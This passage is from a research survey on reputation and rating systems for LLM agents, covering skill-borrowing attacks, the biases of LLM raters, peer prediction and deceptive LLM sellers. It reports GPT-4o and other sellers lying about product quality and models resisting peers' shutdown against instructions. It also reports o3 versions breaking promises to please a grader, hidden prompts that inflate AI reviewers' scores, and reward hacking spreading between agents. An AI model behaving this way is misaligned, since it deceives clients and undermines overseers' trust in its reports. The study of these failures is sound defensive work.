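Designers must also decide how finely to divide skills. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the instructions left out something only the user knew. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask the user, and 78.1% when the researchers supplied the missing information. A single record for "shopping" would hide this difference. Separate records for clear and vague requests would show it, but each would contain less evidence, and a new agent may have only one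 or two jobs in any narrow category.

### Borrowing evidence from related skills

If an agent has done little work in one skill, its record in a similar skill may help to predict its performance. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how much of that record to use. Their formula for an agent's score in skill *k* is

score(k) = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ oⱼ / Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ

Here *nⱼ* is the number of checked jobs the agent has done in skill *j*, and *oⱼ* is its average result on those jobs, from 0 to 1. The weight *Wₖⱼ* is 1 for the target skill, β for a related skill and 0 for an unrelated one. Setting β to 0 keeps every skill separate, and setting all the weights to 1 produces a single global score.

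Suppose an honest agent succeeded in 8 of 10 jobs in the target skill and 9 of 10 in a related one. With β = 0.1, its score is

(8 + 0.1 × 9) / (10 + 0.1 × 10) = 8.9/11 = 0.81

Xia and Wang measure the quality of a delegator's choices by routing regret, which is the true ability of the best available agent minus that of the agent chosen. In their simulations, 12 agents offered four skills in two related groups. One global score was good enough when the agents had similar strengths, while a separate score for each skill worked well when their strengths differed and each agent had plenty of jobs in every skill.

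Borrowing helped when strengths differed, evidence was scarce and the skills were related. With one job per agent in each skill, it cut average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A weight of 0.1 gave almost all the benefit. Borrowing between unrelated skills led to slightly worse choices than keeping the skills separate. Xia and Wang avoided this with an adaptive weight, which multiplies β by the correlation between the two skills across all agents and is zero if that correlation is zero or negative.

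Some evidence suggests that language models that are better at one skill tend to be better at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type. These figures are partly due to comparing old and new models together, because a model that is years newer tends to be better at everything. A delegator choosing among agents built on similar recent models should expect weaker correlations.

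### What 14 real agents showed

To see whether skill-specific scores would help with real agents, Xia and Wang analysed published results from AppWorld, the benchmark on which *AppWorld-UL* builds. A program checks whether each task succeeded. The results covered 14 agents, which combined various software designs with four language models and all attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang assigned each task to one of seven apps and treated each app as a skill.

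| Rule for choosing an agent | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent overall | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task, with hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing by app raised the average score by 0.041. One agent led on phone tasks, another on payments and a third on music. Choosing this way still missed most of the possible improvement, because the best agent also varied from task to task within an app. *DecisionBench* (2026) similarly estimates that perfect delegation would improve results by 15 to 31 percentage points. In its experiments, however, giving agents information about their peers did not measurably improve the finished work.

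The gain of 0.041 is probably too high, because Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app and measured its lead on the same tasks. An agent that was merely lucky therefore counted as a specialist. When every agent has attempted every task, this method cannot show a loss. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance could easily decide which of 14 agents came first.

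The other results fit this explanation. Three subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per app showed gains of 0.059 to 0.089, while a harder set with about 48 per app showed a gain of 0.010. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would produce the same pattern. Choosing the agents on one set of tasks and testing them on another would show how much of the gain is real.

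The results illustrate how skill-specific scoring works, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do now because the language models date from 2024. On the same benchmark, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists success rates of 18% for an agent using GPT-4 Turbo and 73% for one using Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025.

### How a record in one skill captures another

Borrowing makes reputation laundering possible. Suppose an agent has no record in the target skill and has done *B* jobs in an easy related skill, all of them perfectly. Its score in the target skill is

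(0 + β × B × 1) / (0 + β × B) = 1

Both β and *B* cancel out. A single perfect job in the easy skill therefore gives the agent a score of 1.00 in a skill it has never shown, compared with the honest agent's 0.81. In the invoice example, if the system gave translation work even a small weight in the invoice score, agent D's invoice score would equal its translation success rate, and D could overtake agent B without intending to deceive anyone.

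Xia and Wang tried this attack on the AppWorld data with an agent that did note-taking tasks perfectly but could do no phone tasks. The two skills had a correlation of 0.86 among the real agents, so borrowing between them seemed justified. The attacker won the phone tasks at every borrowing weight from 0.05 upwards, and regret on those tasks rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack also worked with fresh identities that had done a few note-taking jobs, and with a group of false identities that shared 24 jobs among them.

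Prakash's remedy cannot stop this attack, because the attacker's note-taking record can be genuine and an independent party could verify every job in it. The correlation of 0.86 comes from the honest agents in the data, so it is weak evidence about an agent that someone has built to be good at only one of the two skills.

The attack can also mislead the system's operator. Before the attack, the measured value of choosing by skill was 0.19 for this pair of skills. Once the attacker joined, its perfect note-taking record made it look like the best agent overall, and the measured value fell to −0.06. An operator who saw that figure might return to a single global score.

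### Which defences work

Most of the obvious defences leave the attacker's score unchanged:

- A limit on how many easy jobs an agent can count has no effect, because one job is enough.
- A cap on the borrowing weight fails because any positive weight cancels out.
- Adaptive weights also cancel out, and they stay high in this case because the two skills really are correlated among honest agents.
- Flagging agents that have a perfect record in one skill and none in the target identified every attacker, with no false alarms, but the delegator still hired them unless it acted on the flag. The simulated attackers also fitted the description exactly, so this was an easy test.

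The defence that worked, which Xia and Wang call a zero-evidence gate, was to refuse to borrow for any agent without at least one checked job in the target skill. It cut the regret from 0.94 to 0 and kept the benefit of choosing by skill among the honest agents.

An attacker can get past the gate by attempting the target skill and failing. If it fails *m* jobs there, its score becomes βB/(m + βB), so the amount of easy work matters again. To beat an honest agent with a score of *h*, it needs

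B > m × h / [β × (1 − h)]

At β = 0.1, an attacker with one failure needs 43 perfect jobs in the easy skill to match the honest agent's score of 0.81, and an attacker with two failures needs 85. In the AppWorld test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 easy jobs. Attackers with two or more failures did not succeed, but the test stopped at 64 easy jobs, so they might have succeeded with more. For an automated agent, 64 note-taking tasks may cost very little compared with the value of a job that gives access to supplier payments.

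The formula has a loophole that is easier to exploit. An attacker that gets one easy job right in the target skill passes the gate with a perfect score, because it has no failures on record. Adding the Beta system's two imaginary outcomes to the target skill reduces this problem. A single perfect job in another skill then gives a score of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, while the honest agent has 9.9/13, or 0.76. An attacker with no work in the target skill now needs 22 easy jobs in other skills to overtake the honest agent.

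This change also makes a cap on borrowing effective. If an agent's borrowed evidence can count for at most one outcome in total, an agent with no direct evidence cannot score above 2/3. Agent D's translation work would give it a modest head start over agent C, but D would still rank below an agent with a good record on invoices. Xia and Wang did not test this variant.

The gate may also disadvantage honest agents more than the AppWorld test suggests. All 14 agents had attempted tasks in every app, so the gate never affected any of them. In an open market, most agents will have no record in most skills, which is when evidence from a related skill would be most useful. A competent agent entering a new field would need a trial job before any of its earlier work counted.

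These methods apply only where a program can check the result, as with payments, data tasks and much coding. Xia and Wang exclude summarising, writing and translation, for which the available evidence is a client's opinion. Agent D's hundreds of good reports for translating contracts are therefore client ratings, and a delegator would have to judge how reliable the clients are before relying on their ratings.

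## Language models as raters

When agent D's translation clients are LLM agents, language models form the opinions that make up D's record. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from research on "LLM judges", models that grade other models' output.

Language models' grades can be informative. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents answered questions and graded one another's answers, and the grades closely tracked accuracy on two sets of questions with known answers. The older reputation models assume that grades are informative, but they also assume that raters make independent mistakes and hold every agent to the same standard.

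### Fifty raters that count as three

Raters' errors are correlated if the raters tend to misjudge the same work. Let ρ be the average correlation between two raters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The effective number of raters is then

n(eff) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as that of the *n* correlated ones. With ρ = 0.3, fifty raters are equivalent to 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

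*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the error correlation ρ for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair.

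People disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on the same pairs.

Better models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the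 best single model's 90.5%.

These experiments gave every model the same items, but an agent's clients usually rate different jobs. The clients' errors may therefore be less correlated, unless the agent keeps making a kind of mistake that most models miss. If agent D often mistranslates legal terms and most models don't notice, most of its clients will overrate it for the same reason.

Correlated errors make a Beta score look more reliable than it is. Suppose 45 of 50 raters report a good result and five report a bad one. The score is 46/52, or 0.88, and TRAVOS's confidence, with a margin of 0.1, is 98%. If ρ is 0.3, the system should scale the reports down to about 2.9 good and 0.3 bad, which lowers the score to 0.75 and the confidence to 39%. Scaling corrects the amount of evidence, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Adding raters who make the same mistake would only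 raise the confidence in a score that is too high.

A majority filter can remove the raters who are right, even when every rater is honest. Suppose 47 raters overlook a fault and three report it, so the pooled score is 48/52, or 0.92. As in the earlier example of forged reports, the plausible range for a rater with a single bad report ends at 0.90. The pooled score is above that range, so the filter drops the three careful raters and the score rises to 0.98.

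TRAVOS and FIRE compare each rater's reports with the delegator's own later experience. If the delegator runs on the same model as most of the raters, it may miss the same faults they do. It would then treat those raters as accurate and give less weight to the raters who reported the faults.

### Favouring familiar work

A model may also overrate its own output, or that of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with requirements that a program can check, so they knew which outputs had failed. Twelve models judged whether their own and other models' outputs met each requirement. The researchers divided the rate at which a model wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

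On coding problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, while two of the twelve models had ratios slightly below 1. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it very rarely passed other models' faulty code. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven models had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Many models also favoured other models from their own family. On medical conversations, where a program could not check the responses, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

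The main objection to claims of self-preference is that a model may pass its own faulty answer because the question is hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies with an extra control. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. On average, this rate accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference when authors' names were hidden, after excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

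Self-preference also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in weaker Claude models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own work. The bias is probably real in some models but smaller than the early studies suggested.

The inflated rating matters more to a delegator than its cause. A model that misreads a contract clause may approve its own faulty translation because it misreads the clause again, even if the translator's name is hidden. Suppose a rater overlooks a quarter of the failures of unrelated agents but half of those of agents that use its own model. An unrelated agent that fails 20% of its jobs will get 15% bad reports. An agent using the rater's model could fail 30% and get the same 15%. If one model family is popular among clients, operators can improve their ratings by switching to it, even if it does worse work.

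Some designs have this risk built in. *DRF* (2025), a reputation system for LLM agents, uses the same model, DeepSeek-R1, to do the tasks and evaluate the results.

### Leniency and shifting scales

LLM raters are better at recognising good work than at rejecting bad work. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. For every judge, the most common error was accepting an unfinished task.

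Leniency narrows the gap between the ratings of good and bad agents. Suppose a rater approves 95% of good jobs and 40% of bad ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 84% favourable reports, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 73%, so a 20-point difference in success rate becomes an 11-point difference in ratings. Scores on a longer scale can have a similar problem because, as *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes, LLM raters tend to avoid both extremes.

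Leniency varies between raters, which makes it harder to correct. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but leniency on borderline items ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the average leniency from 81% to 52%. An agent whose clients use a lenient model could therefore outrank a better agent with stricter clients.

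Sample ratings in a prompt can also change a rater's standard. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), when most samples were acceptances, judges accepted 83% to 86% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than the human consensus. Samples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect.

Raters may also copy the scores they see. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. A delegator reads an agent's reputation before hiring it, so the old score may still be in the model's context when it rates the job. If early ratings influence later ones, a few false reports at the start could have a lasting effect. The delegator can reduce this risk by having a fresh copy of the model write the rating without seeing the score.

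### When a bad rating has consequences

Raters in a reputation system know that a low rating can lose an agent future business. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling models about such consequences makes them more lenient. Three open-weight models judged whether each of 1,520 fixed responses was safe. The researchers either told the models nothing about the consequences or said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wider use.

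On two safety benchmarks, mentioning any of these consequences reduced the share of "unsafe" verdicts by about 3 percentage points on average. The largest drop was from 33.1% to 23.3%, for subtly harmful responses. One of the models wrote out its reasoning, but a keyword search of its 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed their effect.

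The effect was inconsistent, however. The share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, rose in 16 and did not change in 10. Some of the falls came from responses that were safe, so leniency made those verdicts more accurate. The largest drop probably overstates the usual effect, because it is the most extreme of many results.

A rater's history with an agent may also affect its ratings. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted against instructions to protect another model from shutdown. A follow-up, *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive*, found that graders favoured agents they had worked well with before, and that they protected human employees from dismissal about as often as they protected agents. These tests involved shutdown or dismissal, so a rater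 may be less protective when a bad review only loses an agent some customers. But if the effect does carry over, long-standing clients, which know an agent best, may also be the most reluctant to report its failures.

### Instructions hidden in the work

The work being rated can contain text meant to influence the rating. A language model may treat this text as an instruction, even if a person looking at the same document would not see it.

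This has already happened in academic publishing. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) discusses manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and cites a test where such instructions raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. It also found that the instructions had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured only a modest rise in scores and little change in the written reviews. A high score beside a critical review may therefore be a warning sign of manipulation.

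Unlike ballot stuffing, this attack needs no false identities or accomplices. The rater is a real client that paid for a real job and reports in good faith, so identity checks, deposits and tracing the rater's funding would not detect the attack. TRAVOS would eventually give the deceived rater's reports less weight, but the agent that deceived it could move on to new clients.

One defence against instructions hidden in a work is to add a reviewer that never reads the original. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared several systems for reviewing papers and found that, on one measure, embedded instructions only mildly affected one system. It suggests this may be because that system's final reviewer did not receive the instructions. Another system also examined images of the pages, in which the hidden text did not appear.

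### Choosing and calibrating raters

Using raters from different model families reduces shared errors, but not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Even an unlimited number of raters with a correlation of 0.34 would be equivalent to fewer than three independent raters.

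Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Small open models shared fewer of their errors with other models. Adding five of them to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a weaker rater can make a vote less accurate even when it adds independent evidence. Because the small models made many more mistakes, a vote of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%.

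A system could limit the total weight of ratings from each model family, much as Xiong and colleagues propose capping the total weight of each group of raters that share a funder. It would need proof of which model each rater uses, which is as hard to obtain for raters as for the agents they rate.

A fixed rubric replaces an overall impression with specific questions, such as whether every clause of a translated contract is present and whether all the figures match. Reports are easier to compare if every client answers the same questions. Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed much less self-preference with rubrics than when choosing between two answers, but about as much as when giving each answer a single score. Having five models from different families vote on each question reduced self-preference further but did not remove it.

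Calibration means testing a rater on jobs whose quality is already known. If the tests show that it approves 95% of good jobs and 40% of bad ones, the system can estimate an agent's true success rate from its share of favourable reports:

true rate = (favourable share − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40)

A favourable share of 73% then becomes 0.33/0.55, or 60%, which is the correct rate in the earlier example. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses a set of known answers to fit a statistical correction for the same tendency. It also tries a minority veto, the reverse of the majority filter, in which a few objections can reject an answer. The veto helps when most raters are too lenient, but in an open market it would give bad-mouthers great power.

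The system has to repeat the calibration whenever a rater's model changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new model can change the order in which a judge ranks answers, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't restore the old scale. The paper recommends testing each new version on a fixed set of examples before using its ratings. Calibration measures a rater's ability, not its honesty. A dishonest rater could recognise the test jobs, rate them carefully and lie about the rest.

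### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards honest ratings when nobody knows the right answer. The system pays each rater according to how well its report predicts that of another rater, called the peer.

Suppose 80% of translation agents are good and satisfy 90% of their clients, while the rest are poor and satisfy 40%. Overall, 80% of clients are satisfied. If one client of an agent is satisfied, the chance that another is satisfied rises to 85%. If the first is dissatisfied, the chance falls to 60%. The payment, in dollars, is

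payment = ln[P(peer's report, given the rater's report) / P(peer's report)]

| Rater's report | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | ln(0.85/0.80) = +$0.06 | ln(0.15/0.20) = −$0.29 |
| "Bad" | ln(0.60/0.80) = −$0.29 | ln(0.40/0.20) = +$0.69 |

A client that received a bad translation and expects its peer to be honest faces a 60% chance that the peer will report "good". If the client honestly reports "bad", it can expect to earn 0.6 × (−0.29) + 0.4 × 0.69, or about $0.10. If it falsely reports "good", it can expect to lose about $0.08. A satisfied client also does better by telling the truth.

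A simple reward for agreement would lead the dissatisfied client to lie, because it would have a 60% chance of matching its peer by saying "good" and only a 40% chance by saying "bad". Peer prediction avoids this by giving a larger reward for agreement on an unusual report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models' answers. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how much one model's answer helps it to predict another's. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any known answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In a separate test, ordinary LLM judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models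 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

Shared errors weaken the incentive to rate honestly, because the method rewards predicting what other raters will say. Suppose a careful client finds a mistranslated clause but knows that most models miss this kind of error, so its peer has a 95% chance of reporting "good". An honest "bad" would now lose $0.24 on average, while a false "good" would earn $0.04. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help the expert predict others' mistakes, as a student who solves a hard problem can often guess where classmates went wrong. That might work with a detailed written report, but a one-word rating contains too little information.

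Collusion is a bigger problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes of the original method, and that uninformative reports can pay at least as well. With the payments in the table, honest raters earn an average of $0.03 per report. They would each earn $0.06 if they all always said "good", or $0.69 if they all always said "bad".

The system can recalculate the probabilities from the reports it receives, so that raters earn nothing by giving every agent the same rating. But colluding raters could then agree to call every agent with an even registration number "good" and every other agent "bad". Their reports would predict one another perfectly and earn $0.69 each, without anyone reading a translation. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover a participant that deceives alone but not collusion.

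The payments must also outweigh whatever a rater could gain by lying. In the example, a dissatisfied client gains only $0.18 by being honest. If an agent offered it $20 for a favourable report, the system would have to multiply all the payments by about 110, and each honest report would then cost the system about $3 on average. The system would also need at least two raters for every agent, and most rated agents in the ERC-8004 registries have only one.

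## Language models as rated agents and as buyers

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) showed in a simulated market that sellers can profit from cheating even when all buyers report honestly and can see one another's reports. The cheating sellers were simple scripts. More recent experiments use language models as sellers, buyers or both.

### Scripted sellers against five reputation models

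Kerr and Cohen tested the Beta system, TRAVOS and three other models. Buyers in Tran and Cohen's model learn only from their own purchases. In Yu and Singh's, a buyer with too little experience of a seller uses the kind of referral search that FIRE adapted. In Basic Trunits, a seller stakes "trust units" on each sale in proportion to the sale's value and loses them if it cheats.

The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned tactic. Buyers paid in advance and took 14 days to find out whether a seller had cheated them. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A seller that shipped nothing kept the full price, so it could earn the same profit from a quarter as many sales.

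The planned tactics were:

- Value imbalance: the seller delivers on small sales and cheats on large ones.
- Reputation lag: the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 while its good score lasts, and then opens a new account.
- Re-entry: the seller cheats from the start and keeps changing accounts.
- Proliferation: the seller offers the same product through many accounts, but delivers what it sells.

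The table shows the average profit of a seller using each tactic, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, over the last 500 days of a 1,000-day run.

| Tactic | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
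| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| All planned tactics except proliferation | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Exploiting reputation lag earned less than selling honestly when buyers used Beta or TRAVOS, because these buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts. Re-entry worked better because the cheats advertised every product, including ones they could not supply, which made honest sellers hard to find.

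In proliferation, a seller also floods the market, by listing the same product under many accounts. If two unknown sellers offer a product, and one uses nine accounts while the other uses one, a buyer who picks at random among the listings will choose the first seller 90% of the time. Buyers' ratings can't be used to detect this, because the seller doesn't cheat anyone. The tactic would be easy to copy in an agent registry such as ERC-8004, where duplicate registrations are already common.

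In the last row of the table, each seller ran several tactics at once on separate accounts, so it did not need to know which reputation model the market used. Accounts with bad scores sat idle at no cost, and the successful ones earned the money.

TRAVOS did worse than Beta against every planned tactic. It discounts reports from unproven raters and relies on a buyer's own experience when the buyer is confident in it, which slowed the reaction to a seller that had started to cheat.

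These results show that the weaknesses exist, but they don't measure what a cheat would earn in a live market. Two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, and new accounts were free. On the other hand, Kerr and Cohen did not tune the tactics, so a careful attacker might do better. The Beta system they tested counted every sale equally. Jøsang and Ismail's option of giving valuable jobs more weight would probably have made value imbalance less profitable.

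Kerr and Cohen did not test FIRE, but Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that it has a related weakness. A seller that alternates between honest and dishonest periods can exploit FIRE, Regret, the model by Yu and Singh, and probabilistic models indefinitely if it chooses the right cycle length.

### GPT-4o as a seller

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that were not told to cheat would find the same weaknesses that scripted agents are programmed to exploit. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition five times. Buyers gave each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone could see each seller's totals.

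A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. An honest sale earned $4 for a high-quality product or $1 for a low-quality one, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6. The sellers' instructions listed the profit from each option, including the dishonest one, so they did not have to work this out.

In every round, the researchers also asked the sellers how they would act in situations based on Kerr and Cohen's list of weaknesses. All the sellers said they would sell low quality in a final round. They favoured resetting a bad reputation in 63% of answers, but favoured cheating during a delay in ratings in only 16%. These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. In the question about resetting, the researchers told every seller that its own fraud had earned it many bad reviews, whether or not that was true.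 The question about value imbalance was about cutting prices, which the sellers could not do in this market.

In these runs, 26% of the products the sellers listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, and the ten sellers together reset their reputations about 11 times per run. In another set of runs with the same rating system, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were deceptive.

Lei and colleagues' market cannot show whether ratings deter cheating, because every product sold regardless of the seller's rating. As they point out, a seller interested only in profit would have lied about everything. With a production budget of $18 per round, it could have made nine low-quality products and earned $54, compared with $16 from selling four high-quality ones honestly. GPT-4o lied much less. It may tend to avoid lying, or it may have acted on its instructions, which said a higher rating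 might attract more buyers.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a warrant, a deposit on a single product. A buyer who received a low-quality product under a high-quality warrant could pay $1 to challenge it, and the seller would lose $8. If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability *p*, a lying seller earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from honest selling once *p* exceeds 1/4. Deceptive sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, sellers' profits rose by 32%, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

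But warrants were optional, and products without them sold just as well, so a seller could have kept the full $6 by lying without one. The financial penalty therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. Simply offering warrants may have drawn GPT-4o's attention to honesty. Warrants also had no clear benefit after the researchers posted a message about a price war. There were 8 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 10 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

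### A penalty that sellers ignored

Bad ratings reduced sales in the market that Yang, Fan and colleagues simulated in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). The sellers wrote listings for products from real catalogues, and the researchers counted any claim that the catalogue did not support as a fabrication. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

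Even when sellers were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. But their instructions conflicted. One version also told them that their only objective was to beat competitors, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. Sellers fabricated very little when their products differed from their rivals', so the high rates apply to crowded markets for similar goods.

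Yang and colleagues' reputation rule, CARP, uses only the share of customers who complain, because a real platform often cannot check a seller's claims. A seller's reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1 and recovers a little each round. The rule then subtracts

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *c* sets the overall severity, and τ is the complaint rate allowed without penalty. The researchers set τ at 7.5% because about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake. They set λ at about 3.6 because they assumed that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less often, so each complaint against a trusted seller is more significant. At a complaint rate of 20%, a seller with a reputation of 0.9 loses 0.53*c*, while one with a reputation of 0.3 loses 0.26*c*.

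Forgiving a few complaints protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales under CARP and 96% under the Beta system. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. However, a formula generated the complaints, so the test leaves out the shared errors and leniency of LLM raters.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. Their behavior changed only when the software also added a note after each fall in reputation telling them to reverse their latest change because it was hurting them. When the note stayed in the seller's context for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. Without that reminder, sellers went back to fabricating once their reputations recovered.

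Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because a control note with general advice had no effect. But the control note did not tell sellers to reverse anything, and no group received the real note without the penalty. Much of the change could therefore come from sellers simply following the note's instructions. In a live market, the platform does not control the seller's prompt, so the seller's operator would have to add the note.

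A reputation system can help buyers even when sellers ignore it. CARP reduced the sales of low-rated sellers, so fewer buyers encountered their false claims. This protection depends on sellers keeping the same identity long enough for complaints to take effect, and sellers in this market could not return under new names.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to a falling score. When Yang and colleagues told the sellers to keep complaints just below the level that triggers a penalty, the sellers overshot badly and lost their reputations. A more capable model might judge the limit better. A seller that calculated it perfectly could mislead some buyers without penalty, but only about 2% of them under the main settings.

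### Learning what the rater rewards

A rated agent may also respond to ratings too closely, by doing whatever pleases the rater instead of the task. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Aiming for the grader's approval and aiming to do the job produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two in three steps:

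1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the model's users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

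Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to match the grader's preferences more often on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

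These percentages do not predict how a released agent would treat its clients, because the versions of o3 lacked safety training and the grader was part of a training process rather than a customer. A client's rating changes a model only if the operator uses ratings to train it or to choose between versions. In that case, what raters fail to check could affect how the agent behaves. For example, if clients check only that the totals in a reconciliation match the bank statement, an invoice agent could earn good ratings by forcing the last few invoices to fit.

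The 9% figure is more encouraging, because the same late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Better checks might therefore improve an agent's behavior as well as the accuracy of its record, at least for work the agent expects someone to check.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

A published record can also show other agents how to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

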